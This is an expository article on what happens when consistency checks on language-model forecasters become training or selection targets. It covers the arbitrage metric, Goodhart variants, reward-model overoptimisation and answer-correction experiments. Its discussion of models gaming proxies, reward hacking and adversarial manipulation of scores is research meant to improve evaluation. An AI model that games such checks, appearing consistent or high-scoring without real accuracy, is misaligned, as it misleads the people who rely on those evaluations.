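# Goodhart effects when consistency checks become training targets

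## Consistency checks and Goodhart's law

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions satisfy a relation that the true answers must satisfy. Suppose a forecasting model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and, when asked separately, gives a probability of 0.6 that the event will not happen. The two probabilities should sum to 1 but sum to 1.1, so at least one of them is wrong, though nobody can yet say which.

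Consistency checks are useful because they need no answer key. A question about the year 2028 has a ground truth, or correct answer, but nobody can look it up today. Much the same is true of a chess program's rating of a position when the program plays better than any human. But needing no answer key also makes the checks tempting to train on. Developers who train or select a model to pass them are using consistency as a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for correctness, which is what they want. Goodhart's law is the observation that proxies tend to become less reliable when they are used as targets.

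### What a violation proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in a general form. Let f be a model that takes an input x and returns an answer f(x), and let y be the ground truth for x, which exists but which nobody knows. A check is a pair of conditions that a human can verify: P, on the inputs, and Q, on the answers. The pair must be such that whenever P holds of some inputs, Q holds of their true answers. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

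P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the opening example, P is the condition that the second question negates the first, and Q is the condition that the two probabilities sum to 1.

If P holds and Q fails, at least one answer is incorrect. If every answer were correct, each f(xᵢ) would equal yᵢ, and Q would hold of the answers because it holds of the truths. This reasoning doesn't depend on how capable the model is, which is why the method appeals to people who worry about evaluating systems that outperform them. Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that hold without exception, so that every violation they found would be a real mistake. They accepted that they would find fewer mistakes that way, but still found many. When they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions, for instance, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

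"The true answer" needs a careful definition for forecasts, because the event will either happen or not, and a forecast of 0.5 matches neither outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) require the relation to hold for every possible set of outcomes, and also for the probabilities that a correct model of the world would give after accounting for real chance. By this second standard, 0.5 and 0.6 cannot both be right.

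Passing a consistency check does not prove that a forecaster's answers are true, because false answers can pass too. For example, a forecaster that assigns 0.9 to a statement and 0.1 to its negation passes the negation check, and so does one that assigns 0.1 and 0.9.

Passing a consistency check also shows only that a model is consistent on the inputs tested. One counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but proving consistency over all inputs is infeasible for most relations. A random sample can miss serious failures. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of superhuman strength that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They generated 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to who should win, and compared the engine's ratings before and after these changes. The ratings differed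 by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of the positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09 per cent. At that rate, a tester who drew 500 positions at random would more likely than not see none of the large errors. An algorithm that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

### Scoring a violation

Paleka and colleagues use ten relations between forecasting questions. The five simplest are below, where F(A) is the probability the forecaster gives to A.

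| Relation | Questions | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, which asks the same thing in other words | F(A) = F(B) |
| Consequence | A; B, which must be true if A is | F(A) ≤ F(B) |
| Conjunction | A; B; A and B | max(F(A) + F(B) − 1, 0) ≤ F(A and B) ≤ min(F(A), F(B)) |
| Disjunction | A; B; A or B | max(F(A), F(B)) ≤ F(A or B) ≤ min(1, F(A) + F(B)) |

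Paleka and colleagues measure the size of each consistency violation with what they call the arbitrage metric, because a pass-or-fail verdict would be too crude. For example, an election model that gives a candidate 48 per cent on one run and 50 per cent on the next is technically inconsistent, but the difference is too small to justify rejecting the model. The metric treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices at which it must accept bets. A bettor can guarantee a profit, however the events turn out, exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they fit no probability distribution over the possible worlds. The metric is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee.

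The market in question is a logarithmic one with a subsidy of one dollar. A trader who moves the price of an event from F to p earns log p − log F if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it does not. (Either amount can be negative.) For the negation check, write a for the forecaster's probability of A and b for its probability of not A. The bettor's best plan is to move the first price to some p and the second to 1 − p, and the profit from the two trades together is then

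2 log p − log[a(1 − b)] if A happens,

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b] if A does not happen.

Raising p increases the first amount and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where the two are equal. Solving for that p and substituting it back gives the formula for the violation:

V(a, b) = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

When b = 1 − a, the expression in the large brackets equals 1 and V is zero, as it should be. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor moves them to about 0.45 and 0.55 and is guaranteed a profit of about 0.01, or one cent. If they are 0.5 and 0.51, the guaranteed profit is about 0.0001. A discrepancy one tenth the size gives about a hundredth of the profit, so the small variation between runs has almost no effect.

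The metric penalizes violations more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by the same 0.1 as answers of 0.5 and 0.6, so the mostly linear scores that Fluri and colleagues had used would rate the two violations as equally bad. The formula above gives about 0.057 for the first pair, more than five times the value for the second. The larger penalty seems right because an answer of 0.89 for A implies 0.11 for not A, and a probability of 0.11 for a rare event is very different from 0.01.

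The threshold between noise and failure is a matter of choice. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, which is about its value in the opening example. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks they built from questions on public forecasting platforms.

The metric expresses every relation's violations in the same unit, so an evaluator can add them up and give each forecaster a single total. This total is convenient for measurement, and it is also the kind of number a training procedure needs as its target.

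### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The better-known version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities.

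The American psychologist Donald Campbell had the same worry about school tests. He wrote in 1976 that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that once test scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the teaching too. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, so scores rose but were no longer a good measure of what the pupils knew.

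Goodhart's law threatens the statistical link between consistency and accuracy. Models with fewer violations have so far tended to be more accurate forecasters, and a reader who takes a low violation score as a good sign is relying on that tendency. Training on the checks can make a low score weaker evidence of accuracy, although a violation still proves an error as a matter of logic. Paleka and colleagues, who reported the tendency, also warned that a learning model could "Goodhart" consistency if developers used it as a training metric.

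Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects partly for the noise that separates it from the goal. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the observed relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the person using the proxy intervenes in the system and breaks the connection that made the proxy informative. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent, whose goals differ from those of the person using the proxy, causes the collapse.

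*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising language models against a learned proxy for quality, illustrates causal Goodhart with the length of an answer. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length correlates with quality but does not cause it. Optimising for length therefore produces longer answers that are no better. The paper says its experiments were unlikely to capture adversarial effects because the models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy, and it cautions against extrapolating the results to models that are.

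Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanisms often occur together. The regressional and extremal kinds require only selection, so a developer who never trains on a check but picks the model that does best on it is still exposed to both.

### How a check comes to exert pressure

The most direct way to make a consistency check a target is to use it as a training reward. The model answers related questions, and the training process computes the violation and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Paleka and colleagues suggest training language models this way to minimise their consistency metrics, but they leave open whether forecasting would improve. In the opening example, a model that answers 0.5 and 0.6 can reduce its violation to zero by moving to 0.4 and 0.6, to 0.5 and 0.5, or to 0.95 and 0.05. The reward is the same for each pair, regardless of which is closest to the truth.

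Fluri and colleagues point out that many semi-supervised and self-supervised learning methods, which learn largely from unlabelled data, already enforce consistency during training by making a model give matching outputs for altered versions of one input. Developers typically use these methods where correct labels are expensive, but they can still pay for a few hundred labels to check whether accuracy has suffered. They can't do this check where the ground truth is unknowable for now.

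A check can also filter training data. The developer collects many model answers, discards the sets that break a relation and trains on the rest. The violation score isn't part of the training objective, but it determines which examples the model learns from, and a set of wrong answers that agree with one another passes the filter as easily as a set of right ones. Paleka and colleagues raise the possibility of repairing inconsistent answers instead of discarding them. The prices that the bettor would set form a consistent forecast, so a model that had answered 0.5 and 0.6 could learn from targets of about 0.45 and 0.55. They compare a repeated version of this to AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned from the results of its own search.

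Finally, a consistency score can be used to choose between models. A team with a dozen saved versions of a model, or a customer comparing vendors, can choose the one with the fewest violations. Paleka and colleagues built a benchmark that would suit this use, with 3,000 checks on questions that will not resolve until 2028. A single choice exerts far less pressure than a reward does because it can only select behaviour that one of the candidates already has. A reward acts at every training step and can produce new behaviour. But the effect of selection accumulates when a team makes a choice every week and builds on the winner, and it is easy to overlook because the team never trained on the check.

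From here on, a training relation is any relation whose checks influence in any way how developers train or choose a model. An evaluation relation is one that developers use only to judge the resulting model. If a team ranks saved versions of its model by their negation violations, negation is a training relation, even if the training data contained no pairs of a question and its negation.

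## Selecting hard on a consistency score

Keeping the candidate with the fewest violations usually works better than picking at random, but the winner will tend to be worse than a team would expect from its score. Under some conditions, a team can also end up with a worse model by choosing from 1,000 candidates than by choosing from 100.

Here, a candidate's consistency score is the negative of its total violation, so higher is better and a perfect score is zero. The candidates may be whole models or sets of answers sampled from a single model.

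### The winner's luck

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart treats the score as quality plus noise:

S = Q + Z

Q is the candidate's quality, such as the accuracy of its forecasts, which nobody can measure yet. Z is everything else that affects the score, such as luck in which checks the tester drew or a habit of answering in round numbers, which sum to 1 more often. We assume that Q and Z are independent and normally distributed, with variances v and w. We measure both relative to the average candidate, so their means are zero.

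To find the expected quality of a candidate with a given score, write Q as a multiple of the score plus a remainder, Q = kS + R, and choose k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score:

Cov(Q − kS, S) = v − k(v + w) = 0, so k = v / (v + w)

For normal variables, no correlation means independence. The score therefore carries no information about R, whose mean stays at zero, and

E[Q | S = s] = s · v / (v + w)

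The correlation between quality and score, ρ, is √(v / (v + w)), so k equals ρ². If each quantity is measured in its own standard deviations, the expected lead in quality is ρ times the lead in score.

Suppose a team scores 100 candidates and keeps the highest scorer. If scores are normally distributed, the top score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the winner's expected quality is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. At that correlation, noise has three times the variance of quality, so on average three quarters of the winner's lead in score is luck. Selection still helps a good deal, since a candidate 1.25 standard deviations above the mean is better than almost nine in ten of the others. But in about one selection in twelve, the winner is worse than the average candidate.

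The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, which auction theorists call the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score.

A longer test removes part of the noise. If two of the three units of noise variance come from the choice of checks, a test four times as long cuts those two units to half a unit, which raises the correlation to 0.63 and the winner's expected quality to about 1.6. The third unit remains at any test length because it reflects lasting differences between candidates that affect their consistency but not their accuracy.

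The score also becomes less useful for choosing among candidates that already score well. In the example, the correlation of 0.5 across all candidates falls to about 0.18 within the top 1 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that in the normal model this correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. Expected quality keeps rising, which is why Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

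### Rare, large errors

The benign result depends on how the noise is distributed. Suppose the example is unchanged except that the scoring program has a fault: for one candidate in a thousand, regardless of quality, it misreads the answers and records a score ten standard deviations too high. The winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above the mean, is then as follows.

| Candidates | Without the fault | With the fault |
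|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.75 |

The fault seldom appears among 100 candidates. Among 1,000, it more likely than not affects at least one, and a faulty candidate then wins regardless of its quality. The winner's expected quality falls to a low of about 0.45 near 3,000 candidates and then recovers, because by 10,000 about ten candidates have faulty scores and the best of those ten wins on the ordinary part of the score.

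The recovery happens only because every fault adds the same amount. If faults came in all sizes, the winner would be the candidate with the biggest fault, and a larger pool would just supply a bigger one. Such noise has a heavy tail, meaning the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the effect of accepting only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the accepted candidates returns to that of the whole pool. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. An extreme score can come from high quality or from a huge error, and whichever has the heavier tail is the more likely cause.

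El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and several distributions of error. With an exponential error, the expected goal rises to a plateau as selection gets harder. With a power-law error, it rises and then drops sharply to its level without selection. During the drop, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates. This happens because, under a power law, if an error is known to exceed x, its expected excess over x is proportional to x. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the threshold, so if it does, it tends to overshoot by more.

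El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case to derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. At a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, keeping fewer than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Most selection in ordinary life would fail this rule, but the rule applies only where the errors follow a power law.

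Researchers use different names for these outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law case strong Goodhart because the correlation turns negative. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, the same case is weak Goodhart, because they use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum and "weak" when the expected goal merely stays below its maximum.

The harm in the examples so far is relative to gentler selection. If the error is independent of quality, the accepted candidates can't be worse on average than candidates picked at random, because a better candidate has at least as good a chance of clearing any threshold as a worse one.

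That protection disappears when the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example without heavy tails. Quality follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average receive a normal error with variance 4, and all others are scored exactly right. The score is correct on average at every level of quality, yet as the threshold rises, the expected quality of the accepted candidates goes to zero, the average of the pool, because nearly all the extreme scores belong to mediocre candidates with large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error's tail is thickest for the worst candidates and expected quality falls without limit.

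Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two reward models, which are models trained to score answers as people would, and found mostly normal-looking distributions, with one ambiguous result. They did not test consistency scores, so the argument about those has to rest on how the scores work. A consistency score has a ceiling at zero violations, and no error can lift a candidate above it. The arbitrage metric does have a long tail in the other direction, because a model that gives probability 1 to both a statement and its negation has an infinite violation. An error in that direction may eliminate a good candidate, but it cannot cause a bad one to be selected. If quality also has limits, as it does when measured by the Brier score (the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which cannot exceed 1), then the error has limits and cannot have a heavy tail in the strict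 sense.

The ceiling gives less protection where a mistake can do unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if a measure has no long upper tail but the goal has a long lower one, the difference between them also has a long tail. A model with a perfect consistency score can still make forecasts that lead someone into a ruinous decision, and the gap between score and value is then as large as the loss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this argument speculative because error and goal would not be independent, so their theorems would not apply, but it seems right as far as it goes. With a consistency score, extremely high scores are less of a danger than very bad candidates with perfect scores, and a model can be both very bad and perfectly consistent in many ways.

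### Twenty claims, a million consistent answers

Suppose a tester picks twenty yes/no claims that are logically independent, so any combination of true and false is possible. The tester asks a model about each claim, the negation of each, and the conjunction of each pair, which makes 20 + 20 + 190 = 230 questions and 2²³⁰ possible sets of answers. If the model is perfectly consistent, its first twenty answers determine the other 210, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, perfectly consistent sets of answers, only one of which is entirely correct.

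The checks therefore reject all but one in 2²¹⁰ of the possible answer sets, which is why they catch careless errors so well. They do not show which of the twenty claims are true, which is what the tester wanted to know. The million consistent answer sets have an average of ten claims right. About 2 per cent have fifteen or more right, and one has every claim wrong. Further questions of the same kind, such as paraphrases, disjunctions or conjunctions of three claims, do not reduce the million, since their answers also follow from the first twenty answers.

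Claims that bear on one another leave fewer possibilities.

| How the twenty claims are related | Consistent answer sets |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1,048,576 |
| Ten separate pairs, the first claim in each implying the second | 59,049 |
| A chain, each claim implying the next (sales of at least 20 million, at least 19 million, and so on) | 21 |
| Exactly one is true (which of twenty candidates wins an election) | 20 |

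The reduction can be enormous, and a tester who can choose the questions should prefer claims with many links between them. In the election case, a consistent but wrong answer set has only two of its twenty answers wrong, but it names the wrong winner. Logic alone can't determine which of the twenty sets is true.

Choosing the relations more cleverly would not rule out any of the surviving answer sets. Each set describes a way the world could be, and a consistency check may use only relations that hold in every possible world, since any world might be the actual one.

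Narrowing the possibilities further requires outside information. Each known answer to one of the independent claims halves the number of possible sets of answers, so ten known answers leave 1,024. A tester can also use relations that usually but not necessarily hold, though a violation then no longer proves an error. Mathematics is a partial exception, because axioms settle many claims. A check that enforced everything that follows from the axioms would leave a single set of answers to those claims, but such a check amounts to proving them.

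When the model answers with probabilities, infinitely many sets of answers get a perfect score, because any probability distribution over the 1,048,576 possible worlds produces answers with no violations. One such distribution gives each of the twenty claims a probability of 50 per cent.

Selecting hard on a consistency score produces extremal Goodhart. Among models that fail between a fifth and three fifths of their checks, a lower violation score may well indicate more careful reasoning, which also makes forecasts more accurate. Among models with almost no violations, the scores vary too little to reveal much about quality. The arbitrage metric shrinks the differences further because it gives small discrepancies almost no weight. For example, if two probabilities near 0.5 should sum to 1 but miss by 0.001, the violation is about a millionth. A team that ranks candidates by such small differences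 is ranking them by differences in rounding, and candidates with a score of exactly zero tie.

Retesting the winner on a fresh batch of the same kind of checks can help tell the two effects apart. If its lead came from luck, its score will tend to drop, and a longer original test would have reduced the problem. If it is perfectly consistent but wrong, it will score just as well on every fresh batch.

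### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of optimising a proxy too far date from 2022 and concern learned reward models, not consistency. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts and then optimised a language model against the proxies. Their measure of optimisation was the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. For choosing the best of n answers it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed

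R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve rises to a peak at d = α/2β and then falls, while the proxy's own score goes on climbing. The formula had some predictive success: having chosen it from data up to n = 1,000, they ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 and it fitted. They read the gap between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart, and blamed the eventual fall mainly on extremal Goodhart, since optimisation had produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. The regressional formula derived above can't account for a fall, because expected quality in it always rises with the score.

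Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested. As a related explanation, they suggest that a reward model's error and an answer's quality are dependent, so that the answers it overrates also tend to be bad.

Later papers found the same rise and fall in other settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments of the answers as the gold standard. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for the rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from written grading criteria, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent near training step 240 and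 then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the proxy, which the 2022 curves had left vague. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per question, they found that the best attainable gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. They liken the process to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the example of the 100 candidates.

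An imperfect proxy does not have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that overstates true quality by a constant. Its scores are always wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so selecting on it never does harm. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true quality can change under best-of-n selection: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. The list is incomplete, since quality in the example of the faulty scoring program rises, falls and rises again.

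A proxy's accuracy before optimisation does not determine how well it will serve as a target. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used the judges' preferences to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that gave only a verdict produced the better writer at its peak. One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Even so, the gap between judging well and serving well as a reward weakens any argument for training on consistency that relies on its present correlation with accuracy.

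The curve for a consistency score should differ from all of these because the score cannot improve beyond zero violations, whereas a reward model's score can keep climbing long after quality has peaked. Selecting on the consistency score alone can only narrow the pool to the perfectly consistent candidates, so the final quality is the average for that set. The curve levels off near its top if those candidates are mostly careful forecasters, but only after falling far below it if most of them reached zero violations by giving the same answer to every question.

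## Why consistent models tend to be accurate, and what changes when consistency is raised directly

Besides selecting among existing models, a developer can raise a model's consistency directly, by correcting its answers or training it. The correlation between consistency and accuracy across existing models may then be a poor guide to the result. This problem is called causal Goodhart. Two things that share a cause, such as the length and quality of answers, can be correlated even though changing one doesn't change the other.

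Under the formula S = Q + Z from the last section, a team that picks a candidate whose score is one point higher gains v / (v + w) of a point in quality on average. If a developer instead raises a model's score by one point by making its answers more consistent without improving its knowledge, the whole point goes into Z and quality stays the same.

That is the extreme case, in which consistency itself has no effect on accuracy. It may well have some effect, since a forecaster who notices that 0.5 and 0.6 are inconsistent has a reason to reconsider them.

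### The correlation across forecasters

Paleka and colleagues measured the correlation on language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They ran most of the models with two prompts, one asking only for a probability and one asking for reasoning first, and counted each combination of model and prompt as a separate forecaster. The forecasters answered 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended, so each forecaster had a Brier score to compare with its violations. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

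Besides the arbitrage metric, they used what they call a frequentist metric. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports the share of runs in which an event happens. Its answers would be consistent apart from sampling noise, and the metric expresses a violation as a multiple of that noise. For negation, with a for the probability of A and b for the probability of not A, it is (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero)

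|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The correlations for single relations use the arbitrage metric. The formulas define the five relations missing from the earlier table.

| Relation | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
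| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or: F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But-not: F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional: F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional: F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
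| Expected evidence: F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten, arbitrage metric | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| All ten, frequentist metric | 0.85 | 0.66 |

These correlations come from only fourteen forecasters on the platform questions and twelve on the news questions. The 95 per cent interval is about 0.58 to 0.95 for the 0.85, and about −0.77 to 0.27 for the −0.36. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the forecasters are independent, and several of the fourteen are the same model with a different prompt. The sign of the negation result on news questions is therefore uncertain, but the result does not support the idea that passing the negation check indicates accuracy.

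The conditional check's correlation of 0.92 is the highest of ten, so it is probably partly due to luck, like the winning candidate's score in the last section. But both conditional checks correlate above 0.7 on both sets of questions, which luck alone would rarely produce. The conditional checks probably correlate this well because they require a model to judge how the probability of one event depends on another, as forecasting does, whereas a model can pass the negation check by subtracting its first answer from 1.

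Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and better at forecasting. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that measures neither consistency nor forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. General ability therefore predicts forecasting accuracy, as one would expect if it improved both consistency and accuracy.

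Ability, as measured by MMLU, can't fully explain the 0.85 correlation between violations and Brier scores. If it were the only link, that correlation would equal the correlation of MMLU errors with Brier scores (0.55) multiplied by the correlation of MMLU errors with violations (at most 1), so it could not exceed 0.55. However, MMLU is an imperfect measure of ability, and a better one might explain more. With fourteen forecasters, part of the gap between 0.55 and 0.85 could also be chance.

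Consistency can also rise with a model's size for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Dragonevskiy (2026) measured consistency violations in three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The median violation was 0.024 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and practically zero for the 3 and 7 billion parameter models. But the two larger models were close to certain about almost every answer, whether or not they had grounds to be, and probabilities near 0 and 1 easily satisfy several of the consistency relations. The link between consistency and accuracy may also not hold outside forecasting. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between agreement across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

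If ability drives consistency, training a model to forecast better should reduce its violations. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tests this by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to forecast, and then running the ten checks on the questions that resolve by 2028. Arbitrage violations fell by 15 per cent overall and frequentist violations by 4 per cent. Arbitrage violations fell by 75 per cent for conjunction and 67 per cent for consequence, but increased for negation. Better forecasting did improve consistency, then, but the link was loose. The test doesn't show whether making a model more consistent would improve its forecasts.

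### Correcting the answers

Paleka and colleagues raised consistency directly to see what happened to accuracy. They used a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which wraps around an existing forecaster and answers a question in four steps.

1. The program takes a question, such as whether A will happen, and generates the related questions that a chosen relation needs. For negation, it asks whether A will not happen.
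2. The underlying forecaster answers each question separately, say with 0.5 and 0.6.
3. The program computes the prices that the bettor in the arbitrage metric would set, here about 0.45 and 0.55.
4. It returns the price for the original question, 0.45, as the corrected forecast.

The program adjusts outputs and trains nothing. The underlying forecaster was GPT-4o-mini, whose parameters stayed the same throughout.

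One round of correction doesn't guarantee consistency, even on the chosen relation. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first answer against the second and returns about 0.55. For the second question, it corrects the answer against the third and returns about 0.65, so the two corrected answers still disagree. Repeating the procedure on its own corrected answers shrinks the gap. Paleka and colleagues prove that the violation goes to zero if the repeated corrections settle on values strictly between 0 and 1 and the program always generates the same related questions.

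Repetition is expensive because every round multiplies the number of calls to the model. Correcting one question against all ten relations would cost about two cents for one round and about $2,500 for four. The experiments therefore covered only four versions, with up to four rounds each. The table shows the results on news questions, before correction and after the fourth round.

| Relation corrected | Violation of that relation | Average violation, all ten relations | Brier score |
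|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.030 → 0.046 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003; 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.030 → 0.031 | 0.185 → 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Violations of the corrected relation fell every time, by nearly 90 per cent for negation. Effects on the other relations were mixed. Correcting for negation raised the violation of the conditional relation, the one whose violations had tracked accuracy most closely, from 0.062 to 0.131. Accuracy improved in two versions and got worse in the other two, and Paleka and colleagues conclude that the gains were not reliable. A later section covers whether the effects of training, as opposed to correction, carry over between relations.

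The round-by-round results are more informative than the totals. When the program corrected for paraphrase, the Brier score improved from 0.185 to 0.176 in the first round and then stayed at 0.174 or 0.175, while the violation kept falling, from 0.006 to 0.002. When it corrected for negation, the Brier score worsened to 0.204 in the first round and then barely moved, while the violation fell from 0.012 to 0.004. If consistency itself produced accuracy, the later rounds should also have improved the Brier score.

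Averaging is a simpler explanation for the gain from paraphrase. The corrected forecast averages the two answers (strictly, their log-odds), and averaging two noisy estimates of the same quantity usually gives a better one. Correcting for expected evidence also adds information, because the program prompts for how the event depends on something else. Both the averaging and the added information would help a forecaster who wasn't trying to be consistent.

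This experiment is a limited test of training. It covered one underlying model and at most two relations at a time. Paleka and colleagues expect that a wide variety of consistency checks would be hard for a model to satisfy without forming a consistent picture of the world. Adjusting outputs afterwards can't create such a picture, so the program's failure to improve accuracy leaves open the possibility that training on many checks would.

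### The nearest coherent forecast

A mathematical result seems to contradict the experiment. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007 preprint, published in 2009), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a better total score in every possible world. Bruno de Finetti had begun this line of work with the squared error behind the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues extended it to all continuous proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that no weaker condition is sufficient.

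The proof for the Brier score is geometric. A forecast for n questions is a point f with n coordinates, and each possible world is a point w with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The total Brier score of f in that world is the squared distance between f and w, |w − f|². The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the possible worlds. They form a convex set, which means the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it.

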